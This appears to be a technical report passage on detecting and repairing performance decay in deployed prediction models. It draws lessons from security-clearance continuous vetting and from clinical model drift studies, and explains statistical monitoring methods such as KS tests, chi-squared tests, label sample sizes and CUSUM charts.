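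GAO's findings on continuous vetting received less attention but are more relevant to this report. ODNI requires agencies to report how long they take to reach a decision on alerts that need investigation. GAO could examine six of these figures and found two inaccurate and four incomplete. Agencies must also report how quickly they remove someone's access after a valid alert of an imminent threat, but six of seven agencies had incomplete data. DCSA did not report the figure because its IT systems did not record it. The government can therefore estimate how much sooner it learns of problems, but for most of these agencies it cannot estimate how quickly it acts on the most urgent cases.

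### The Navy Yard shooting

On 16 September 2013, Aaron Alexis, a computer technician who worked for a contractor and held a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had obtained the clearance as a Navy reservist in 2008, and his next reinvestigation was years away. The Navy's investigation and two reviews for the Pentagon, all released in March 2014, describe several earlier warnings.

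| Year | Incident | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Arrest in Seattle for shooting out a car's tyres | Police, and later federal investigators, whose report left out the gun |
| 2008 | Arrest in Georgia for disorderly conduct | Police and his Navy superiors |
| 2010 | Arrest in Texas after he fired a shot through his ceiling | Police and his Navy superiors |
| August 2013 | He told police in Rhode Island that he was hearing voices and that people were following him | Police, naval base security and his employer |

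Automated criminal checks could probably have raised alerts about the 2008 and 2010 arrests soon after police recorded them, without relying on his superiors to report them. Navy rules already required his superiors to report such incidents for a review of his clearance, but they had not done so. However, prosecutors brought no charges over the 2010 shot, and adjudicators might have let him keep his clearance even with an alert.

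The incident in Rhode Island, six weeks before the shooting, was a more urgent warning, and the checks would probably have missed it. Police wrote a report and sent it to the naval base but did not arrest him, so a criminal-record check would not have found the incident. His employer briefly withdrew him from work, spoke to his mother about his mental health and then let him return without telling the government.

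The old system mishandled the 2004 arrest. Investigators found it, but their report left out the gun, so the officials who granted the clearance read about a much less serious incident. More frequent checks would not have corrected the report.

### The Teixeira leaks

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, shared classified documents on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. His case is a closer test of continuous vetting, because DCSA had announced in October 2021 that every Defense Department clearance holder was enrolled.

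The Air Force Inspector General's report, released in December 2023, found that people in Jack Teixeira's unit had seen warning signs for months. In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes from classified material. Supervisors told him to stop, but in October he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing, and in January 2023 someone saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. A few people knew most of this and deliberately kept the full details from security officials, apparently because they feared the officials would overreact. The Inspector General concluded that proper reporting could have shortened the leaks by several months.

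None of this involved an arrest, a debt or a trip abroad, so the automated record checks had little to find. Police had refused Teixeira a firearms permit because of threatening remarks at school, but that was before he received his clearance and so was a matter for the initial investigation. Computer logs did record his reading of classified files, and the FBI used them to build its case after the documents became public. Continuous vetting is supposed to include agencies' own monitoring of computer use, yet nobody used those logs to stop him in time.

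An automated check can find a problem only if it leaves a record, the check covers that record and someone recognises what the record means. The same applies to models. Suppose radiologists notice that the X-ray model often misses pneumonia on images from portable machines, and they stop relying on it for those patients without reporting the problem. The hospital's logs might show normal images, normal scores and no complaints. If the hospital sends a patient home because the model missed her pneumonia, and another hospital later diagnoses it, the first hospital's records might still list her as healthy.

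Requiring staff to report what they notice is not enough. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), a study from the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, examined how often people fail to report security concerns. Failing to report was the norm, however serious the behaviour, according to the summary in ClearanceJobs Blog's *DoD Underreporting Adverse Information is an Issue*. Experts interviewed for another PERSEREC report (2019) recommended clearer rules, training based on realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. A hospital could also ask its radiologists at fixed intervals where the model fails, whether or not a monitor has raised an alert.

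## How do deployed models lose accuracy over time?

When a deployed model gets worse without anyone changing it, its predicted risks usually become too high or too low before it starts ranking cases in the wrong order. The best evidence comes from clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of an outcome such as death or kidney injury. Hospitals use some of these models for years and record what happens to patients, so researchers can compare the predictions with the outcomes.

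### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who won't. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, and a model can rank patients correctly while giving every one of them the wrong probability.

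Suppose a model divides 1,000 surgical patients into 500 with a 4% risk of death and 500 with a 12% risk. In the first year, 20 of the low-risk group and 60 of the high-risk group die, as predicted. Ten years later, surgery is safer and only 10 of 500 low-risk patients and 30 of 500 high-risk patients die, but the model still predicts 4% and 12%. Every prediction is now twice the real risk, yet the AUC has barely moved, from 0.64 to 0.63. If the hospital uses the scores only to decide whom to see first, the error does little harm. If it refuses to operate when the predicted risk is above 10%, it turns away 500 people whose real risk is 6%.

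EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated that risk as it aged. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die and 4.1% did, so its prediction was about 1.4 times the true rate. By the end, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died, which made its prediction 2.7 times the true rate. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Patients had become older on average, and surgeons may have taken on harder cases as anaesthesia and aftercare improved. The model's inputs reflected the patients' higher risk but not the improvements in care.

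### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict kidney injury acquired in hospital, using admissions to veterans' hospitals across the US in 2003. Some were regressions and others were machine-learning models, including a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The team then tested all seven, without updating them, on admissions from the next nine years.

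The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 throughout. Meanwhile, the share of patients who developed a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models overpredicted risk. The error kept growing in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

Regression models don't always drift badly. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, a regression that penalised large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest when predicting death within 30 days of admission. The data are also more than a decade old, so the comparison between methods may not hold for newer models.

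Davis and colleagues concluded that hospitals should update models in response to rapid drift, not only at fixed intervals of a year or two. Officials made a similar argument when they replaced periodic reinvestigation with continuous vetting.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic produced a much faster change. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, supplies a widely used model that warns staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

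Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. One of the people responsible for the decision co-wrote a letter about it, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). The letter calls the alerts spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be a concept shift, since the same fever now often had a different cause.

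The explanation is plausible, but the alert counts don't establish it, because Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have needed an alert. Even correct alerts might have had limited use, since many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. Michigan could act within weeks because nurses reported the problem and a committee had the authority to switch the model off.

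### Decay and stability in recent studies

The Veterans Health Administration uses its Care Assessment Needs score to estimate a veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans. Among the top-scoring tenth, the share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% for scores from December 2016 to 14.3% for scores from December 2020. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this decline added 18,288 false positives.

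Most of the fall occurred because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, while the cut-off still flagged a tenth of them, so a smaller share of those flagged had the outcome. The model ranked veterans about as well as before. The flagged tenth included about 48% of veterans who had the outcome in both years, and the AUC was stable. This is mainly an outcome shift, although the model had also become miscalibrated for the veterans at highest risk. Some of the new "false positives" may have been as ill as the model predicted but stayed away from hospital during the pandemic.

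Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. The largest drop, from 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. Most of the 90 days after the December 2019 scores passed before the pandemic reached American hospitals, so the pandemic may not fully explain the drop.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) follows four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. One of its measures is the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

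| System | AUC before deployment | AUC after six months in use | Slope before deployment | Slope after six months in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from medical images | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, System A's calibration slope fell to 0.88 while its AUC was still 0.81. System D was an exception, since its AUC dropped to 0.83 in the same period while its slope was still 0.95. Someone monitoring only calibration would have been slow to notice the problem with D. Kopanitsa anonymised the systems, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

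Calibration can also fail outside hospitals. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a model of severe tooth loss, built on a 2016 American health survey, to later rounds of the survey without changing it. By 2024 the model's AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but actual cases had fallen from 101% of the number predicted to 79%.

A model's ability to rank patients by risk can last much longer than one might expect from these studies. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the one trained on 2017 data, and the best model used data from 2013. A hospital that needed only a ranking would have lost little by waiting ten years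 to retrain, but the AUC does not show whether the old model's probabilities were still accurate.

### Patients, practice, coding and equipment

The mix of patients changes when a population ages or, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, when a city hospital buys rural practices. Medical practice changes too. Once doctors prescribe statins widely, an older heart-disease model no longer gives the right probabilities. Record-keeping can also change even if the patients don't. Recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose after payment rules made it more lucrative than other causes of death.

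Changes in how hospitals code diagnoses can alter a model's inputs overnight. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to their successor, ICD-10, in 2015, and many old codes have no exact equivalent. On a smaller scale, a routine update to the records software can redefine a variable without anyone telling the people who run the model.

New equipment is a particular risk if a model has learned to rely on the old equipment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and details such as the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Such a model could lose much of its accuracy when the hospital replaces a scanner, even if the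 new one produces better images.

In Kopanitsa's four systems, decay was more closely associated with changes in how staff and software supplied data than with changes in the patients. Missing and late inputs explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for patient characteristics. Recent vital signs and laboratory results were often missing when Systems A and B made a prediction.

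These studies suggest that the main cause of decline differs from place to place. In the two studies of veterans, a falling outcome rate caused much of the decline. In Kopanitsa's systems, outcome rates hardly moved (System A's stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, for instance), so they could not have explained much there.

### When a useful model appears to be wrong

A model can also change the outcomes against which people later judge it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 40% risk, and 40 of them would develop low blood pressure without treatment. Doctors see the warnings and give fluids and steroids, which prevent half of the cases. The hospital then records 20 cases instead of the predicted 40, and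 an analyst concludes that the model overpredicts by a factor of two.

The model correctly predicted what would happen without treatment, but these patients were treated, so nobody observed that outcome. The model will look less accurate as the treatment becomes more effective.

Feedback can also make a harmful prediction look right. In another of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples, a hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant patient with lung failure, so she doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After enough similar cases, engineers retrain the model, and it predicts 0% survival for such patients. ECMO might have saved some of them, but the hospital's records no longer include any such patients who received it and survived.

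van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or rises. They imagine a hospital that has given radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and decides to reserve it for those with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, which widens the gap between the two groups and makes the model's ranking look better than before.

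The proof covers only a simple case, in which a hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, but it is enough to show that accuracy after deployment is not a reliable sign of benefit. In the same paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment. An authority that looked only at accuracy could therefore withdraw a model that saves lives or recertify one that causes deaths.

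### Recalibrate, refit or rebuild

The smallest repair is recalibration, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. If *p* is the old predicted probability, the new one, *p′*, comes from

log(*p′* / (1 − *p′*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of the outcome. Changing the intercept *a* moves all the risks up or down together, and changing the slope *b* spreads them out or pulls them closer together. At the end of the EuroSCORE study, for example, cutting everyone's odds to about 35% of their old value would have brought the average prediction close to the true death rate. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% would then have had a risk of about 8%. As long as *b* is positive, patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't repair a model's ranking.

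| Remedy | What engineers change | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the intercept | One number | Risks are too high or too low on average |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | Two numbers | Risks are also too extreme or too close together |
| Refit | The weight of every input | The inputs now relate differently to the outcome |
| Rebuild | The inputs, and perhaps the type of model | New tests, codes or treatments have made the old inputs inadequate |

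*Learning from drops*, a review of blood tests for cancer, recommends matching the repair to the size and type of the decline and to the amount of new data. Refitting a model with 50 inputs requires estimating more than 50 numbers, and many of those estimates will be poor if there are few recent patients. The choice of repair also depends on how the score is used. The veterans' score is a percentile, so recalibrating the underlying risks would not change which tenth of veterans are flagged.

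Statisticians sometimes use a closed testing procedure to choose among these remedies. They first test whether a refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the original, and keep the original if it doesn't. If it does, they compare the refitted model with a version that has only a new intercept, then with one that has a new intercept and slope, and choose the smallest change that is not significantly worse than refitting.

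This procedure can favour an extensive update that brings only a small gain. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, it favoured refitting in both datasets. In the first dataset, recalibrating the intercept and slope reduced the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.172 to 0.158. Refitting reduced it only to 0.157.

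Recalibration also did well in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, where researchers updated models repeatedly. Every updating strategy worked better than leaving the model unchanged. Closed testing and routine refitting never outperformed recalibration, and often needed far more data to match it.

But updating a model can sometimes make it worse. In the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models were less well calibrated than the one left alone when the event rate stayed constant. When the rate rose or fell, the untouched model drifted and updating helped. If nothing has changed, an update mostly fits the model to chance variation in the latest data.

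This is a reason to wait for evidence of change, but a weaker one where data are plentiful. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* reports that analysts annually recalibrate the model used to compare death rates at veterans' hospitals. Because there are about 550,000 admissions a year, chance variation should have little effect on the result.

Another approach is to build a model that needs less repair. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) presents a method that uses summaries of models from past periods to prepare a new one for future drift. In tests on suicide-risk prediction at two American health systems, the resulting model performed better than alternatives through the coding change and the pandemic, without being retrained on later data.

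### How automatic retraining can make things worse

Retraining a decayed model on recent records can make it underestimate the risk to untreated patients, because those records already include the effects of the old model. In the earlier example, 100 patients had a 40% risk of low blood pressure. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose score is above 30%, and treatment halves the number of cases. The retrained model then gives similar patients a 20% risk, so doctors stop treating them. Without treatment, 40 in every 100 develop the condition, and the next retraining raises the score back to 40%.

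In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can lead to this kind of permanent oscillation between two values. The predictions can also settle on a single value. Suppose doctors respond in proportion to the score, so that a score of 40% leads to treatment that cuts the risk by 40%. Successive models then predict 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and eventually settle near 29%. That figure is accurate for patients whose doctors respond to a score of 29%, but without treatment their risk would be 40%. A doctor who mistook 29% for the untreated risk might decide that these patients could safely go without treatment.

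Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used real intensive-care records to simulate how a model's use can reduce its accuracy. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period, and changed some outcomes in the next as if doctors had acted on its predictions. They then retrained the model on the altered records. In the mildest case, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, the AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model had no effect on care. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the model did not flag, was 0.27 instead of 0.44.

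These figures probably overstate the harm from successful treatment alone. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them. And Vaid and colleagues scored the models against the altered outcomes, so a patient the model had helped to save counted as an error.

Vaid and colleagues tried correcting the problem either by giving the model data on which patients had received care because of a prediction or by leaving those patients out of the training data. Neither correction fully restored performance. Both also require a record of which predictions staff acted on, which many hospitals may not keep. Using one model can also harm the performance of others. In a second simulation, a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injuries also prevented some later deaths, which made the records less useful for training a separate model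 of mortality.

Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a hold-out group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score, so that their outcomes reflect their risk without the model's influence. Retraining on this group would avoid the feedback, but these patients would miss any warning the model could have given. A hospital might accept that for a model that predicts missed appointments, but it would be much harder to justify for one that predicts sepsis.

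## How can a decline be detected in operation?

The surest way to detect a decline is to compare the model's answers with the correct answers, but the correct answers often arrive late or not at all. Operators therefore also test the model's inputs and outputs, which are available immediately. These tests can raise an alert within hours, but they miss any decline that happens while the inputs look unchanged.

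### Tests on the inputs

An input test compares recent inputs with a reference sample, usually the data on which developers tested the model. For a single number such as a patient's age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every age, the analyst works out what share of each sample is that age or younger. The test statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two shares:

*D* = max |F_reference(*x*) − F_recent(*x*)|

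Suppose 40% of the reference patients were 60 or younger, but only 25% of this month's patients are. If no other age cutoff gives a bigger gap, *D* is 0.15. The monitor raises an alert if *D* is larger than chance would usually produce.

Other tests use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Principal component analysis (PCA) can test many inputs together. It compresses them into a few weighted sums and measures how well these reproduce the originals, so it can detect unusual combinations of individually ordinary values.

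Input tests would probably catch a hospital's move to portable X-ray machines, or a software update that starts recording weight in pounds instead of kilograms. But they can't show whether a change matters. The KS statistic *D* has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level with 100 patients in each sample, but only about 0.006 with 100,000 in each. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

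An alert that a model's inputs have changed also doesn't show why they changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a model that predicts which customers a website will lose. Visits by younger users suddenly drop, and a monitor raises an alert. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of visitors, the engineers can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people behave, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed a data format and corrupted the input, retraining would train the model on bad data. The statistic is the same in all three cases, so the engineers have to check error logs and marketing plans to find the cause.

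### Tests on the outputs

An output test makes the same kind of comparison on the model's predictions. It ignores changes in inputs that the model hardly uses, so it should produce fewer irrelevant alerts. For a model that sorts cases into categories, an analyst can count the predictions in each category and calculate

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The pneumonia model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so when 20% of patients are ill, it should flag 26% of all patients, or 13 in a batch of 50. If it flags only 6, χ² is (6 − 13)²/13 + (44 − 37)²/37 = 5.1, which is above the 5% limit of 3.84, so the monitor raises an alert. But with unchanged accuracy, the model would also be expected to flag about 6 in summer, when only 2% of patients are ill.

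An analyst could instead monitor the model's confidence, but this can miss a change in how common each outcome is. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested monitoring of confidence and of predicted labels on two small language models that choose an answer from a list, such as the topic of a news story. Each test stream had 200 normal items followed by 200 in which some or all came from a shifted source, with 50 streams per setting. When the frequencies of the correct answers changed, detectors based on confidence, or on how unusual each input looked, caught 0–1% of streams, because each item still looked ordinary and the model was as confident as before. A χ² test on the last 50 predicted labels caught 95% of fully shifted streams for one model and 99% for the other, after about 36 items on average. When only half of the later items came from the shifted source, it caught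 80% and 86%.

The χ² test also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams, against a target of 5%. The stream results come from a single training run of each model. The models' accuracy did not fall under this shift either, so the test detected a distribution shift without performance drift. An operator might still want the alert, because in the summer pneumonia example accuracy stayed at 90% while most flags became false alarms. The models' confidence was more useful when the later items came from a new subject area, where a running monitor of it detected 97–98% of fully shifted streams.

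### Declines that inputs and outputs do not show

In the earlier example of concept shift, a vaccine and a new virus halved the share of hazy X-rays that meant bacterial pneumonia, while the images looked the same. No input test can detect this, because the distribution of inputs hasn't changed. Output tests fail too, because the model calculates its scores from the images alone, so the same mix of images produces the same mix of scores. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will still raise an alarm 5% of the time, however inaccurate the model has become and however many unlabelled images the test uses.

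*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this limit for models that output a set of possible answers. Old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs place no restriction on the current P(*y* | *x*), so any useful guarantee for every class has to assume something about it. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that the standard theory's guarantees for moving a model to new data depend on how closely the old and new labels agree, which generally cannot be estimated without new labels.

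In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) trained a model on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental-health condition, and built a simulation of the respondents. They then gradually weakened one link in the simulation, so that people who said their mental health interfered with their work became less likely to seek treatment. The model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 78% to below 70%, even though none of the 22 inputs' distributions changed.

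KS tests on the most important inputs detected no change, and the PCA monitor never raised an alert. A Jensen–Shannon monitor, which raised an alert if any of the 22 inputs crossed a limit, did so at 14 of the 21 steps, including when the link had barely weakened. Lafrance and colleagues attributed these alerts to sampling noise. An operator who saw only that monitor might have thought it was working, because it often raised alerts while precision was falling.

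Before deployment, the simulation can also show which relations most need fresh labels. Precision fell below 70% once the link had weakened by about 35%, although that point ranged from 21% to 44% across repeated runs. Weakening the links for four other important inputs by up to half never pushed precision below 70% for long. These results are only as reliable as the simulation, which assumes simple relations between the survey answers.

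Real concept shifts often come with a change in the inputs. A new virus may change what a fever indicates and also bring in more patients with fever, and an input test could detect the extra fevers. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a benchmark in which detectors without labels found concept shift only when the inputs shifted too. The comparison with security vetting holds only if the monitored quantity changes when performance falls. With input and output tests, this depends on what else changes at the same time.

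### How many true answers are enough?

The most direct way to monitor a system is to measure its performance on cases whose true answers, or labels, are known. This can detect all three kinds of shift if they affect the chosen performance measure, but it may require many labels.

Suppose a model was 95% accurate when it was certified, and the operator wants to know if accuracy has fallen to 93%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The usual approximation, derived in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives for a one-sided test

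*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.93 × 0.07)) / 0.02]² ≈ 820

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. In 820 cases, a model that is still 95% accurate makes about 41 errors, and one that is 93% accurate makes about 57. The operator would raise an alert at 52 or more errors. A fall to 90% would take about 150 cases to detect, while a fall to 94% would take about 3,100.

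How long this takes depends on how quickly people can label cases, and on how long the truth takes to emerge.

| Labelled cases per day | Wait if answers are immediate | Wait if each answer takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 days | 33 days |
| 30 | 27 days | 57 days |
| 10 | 82 days | 112 days |
| 1 | 820 days | 850 days |

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) suggests labelling a few dozen cases a day for network traffic, where labelling everything as it arrives is often infeasible. The waits in the table assume that accuracy fell all at once and that every labelled case came after the fall. A gradual decline would take longer to detect.

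If the hospital wants to measure the share of pneumonia patients the model catches, all 820 cases must be patients with pneumonia. When one patient in five has it, finding 820 means labelling about 4,100 patients, and when one in fifty has it, about 41,000. For some warning systems, the event may never occur. The tutorial recommends active learning, in which people usually label the cases that are hardest for the model. This helps improve the model, but its accuracy on those cases will be lower than its overall accuracy, so the operator needs a random sample to measure accuracy.

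Missing labels can be worse than late ones. If doctors order a confirming test only for patients the model flags, the hospital will learn about the model's false alarms but seldom about the cases it missed. The hospital would also have to test a random sample of unflagged patients to estimate how many cases the model misses.

When labels arrive late, the operator can measure only past performance. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) describes a "label frontier", the latest point for which answers have arrived and so the latest point for which accuracy can be calculated. Lafrance and colleagues simulated the effect at 300 cases a day. With immediate labels, a precision monitor first signalled about 10 days into the decline, and with labels a week late it signalled about a week later. With labels a month late, it did not signal during the simulation, partly because the simulation covered only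 about 33 days and the alert would have arrived around day 40.

Even a monitor that uses labels can miss a small concept shift. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models that sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants, with 30 repetitions for each model. They kept the requests unchanged and turned a small fraction of the models' confident correct answers into errors. Their monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points. It detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of repetitions.

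Priye and colleagues don't specify whether the 2,000 probes were labelled cases or all requests. If they were all requests, the monitor had about 100 labels, and the shift would have added only two or three errors to them. The monitor also needed stronger evidence at each check to keep repeated checks from producing too many false alarms. The low detection rate may therefore reflect this labelling budget more than the limits of labelled monitoring in general. But many operators could have a similar budget, and the model would go on handling requests while the decline went undetected.

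### CUSUM charts

An operator could wait for 820 labels and then run one test, but a running total can use each batch as it arrives. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they pass a limit. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, give the standard formula for detecting an increase:

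*U*ᵢ = max(0, *U*ᵢ₋₁ + *X*ᵢ − μ₀ − *K*)

Here *X*ᵢ is the latest measurement, μ₀ is its normal average, and *U* starts at zero. The allowance *K* is half the smallest increase that the operator wants to detect quickly. The chart signals when *U* exceeds a limit *H*.

Suppose radiologists check 100 random cases a week. At 95% accuracy they expect 5 errors, and they want to detect a rise to 7, so μ₀ is 5 and *K* is 1. Each week they add the number of errors minus 6 to a running total, which they reset to zero if it would go negative. They set *H* at 6.

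| Week | Errors in 100 cases | Errors − 6 | Running total *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| 7 | 9 | +3 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | +2 | 7 |

The chart signals in week 8, although no single week looks alarming. A conventional rule applied to each week separately would have required 12 errors in one week to signal. The total was last at zero in week 2, which suggests that the decline began around week 3. A lower limit would have signalled sooner but would also cause more false alarms. The next section discusses this choice.

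A CUSUM can track almost any measurement. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes one that tracked how much new recordings used to detect COVID-19 differed from old ones. This requires no labels but, like any other input test, can miss a decline that occurs without a change in the inputs.

Franck and colleagues designed a CUSUM for calibration, which needs true outcomes. For each case, they calculate how likely the outcome was if the odds have changed by a chosen factor, divide that by how likely it was if the model is calibrated, and add the logarithm of the result to the running total. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% risk, and the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds, which would make the risk 33%. If the patient has the outcome, the total rises by log(0.333/0.2) = 0.51. If not, it falls by 0.18. The total therefore falls by an average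 of about 0.04 per patient when the true risk is 20%, and rises by an average of about 0.05 when it is 33%.

In simulations, this chart raised a false alarm after an average of 205 to 234 time points when predictions were calibrated, and detected miscalibration after an average of 14 to 43. Franck and colleagues also trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or planes. They added birds and planes after 3,500 monitored images, and the chart signalled on the 33rd image after the change. The conditions were favourable because every true answer was available immediately and half of the new images showed birds or planes. Two of the four versions of the chart missed the change because they were designed to detect a different kind of miscalibration.

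Real hospital data give some support. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) applied a CUSUM chart to a model that predicts nausea after surgery. The chart signalled during the COVID-19 pandemic when the researchers left the model unchanged, but the model stayed well calibrated when they kept retraining it.

A signal from labelled data still has to be investigated. A useful model can appear miscalibrated if doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcome, as in the earlier example of low blood pressure. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* points out that corrupted inputs and a real concept shift can look the same on an error-rate monitor. Franck and colleagues therefore suggest finding out what changed before recalibrating.

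### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy before the labels arrive. The simplest uses the model's confidence. Suppose the X-ray model is 98% sure of its answer on 600 of 1,000 images and 90% sure on the other 400. If it is right as often as its confidence implies, its accuracy is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 90% = 94.8%. If next month it is 98% sure on only 400 images and 90% sure on 600, the estimate falls to 93.2%.

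This works only if the model's confidence is still calibrated. After the vaccine and the new virus, the estimate for hazy images would stay at 80%, twice the true figure. The studies of hospital models found that calibration often deteriorates first, so the estimate can fail when it is needed. *FMMO* (2026), which presents a framework for monitoring without labels, acknowledges that such estimates depend on the model's confidence, not on true labels. It recommends combining several methods. The framework is designed for input shift.

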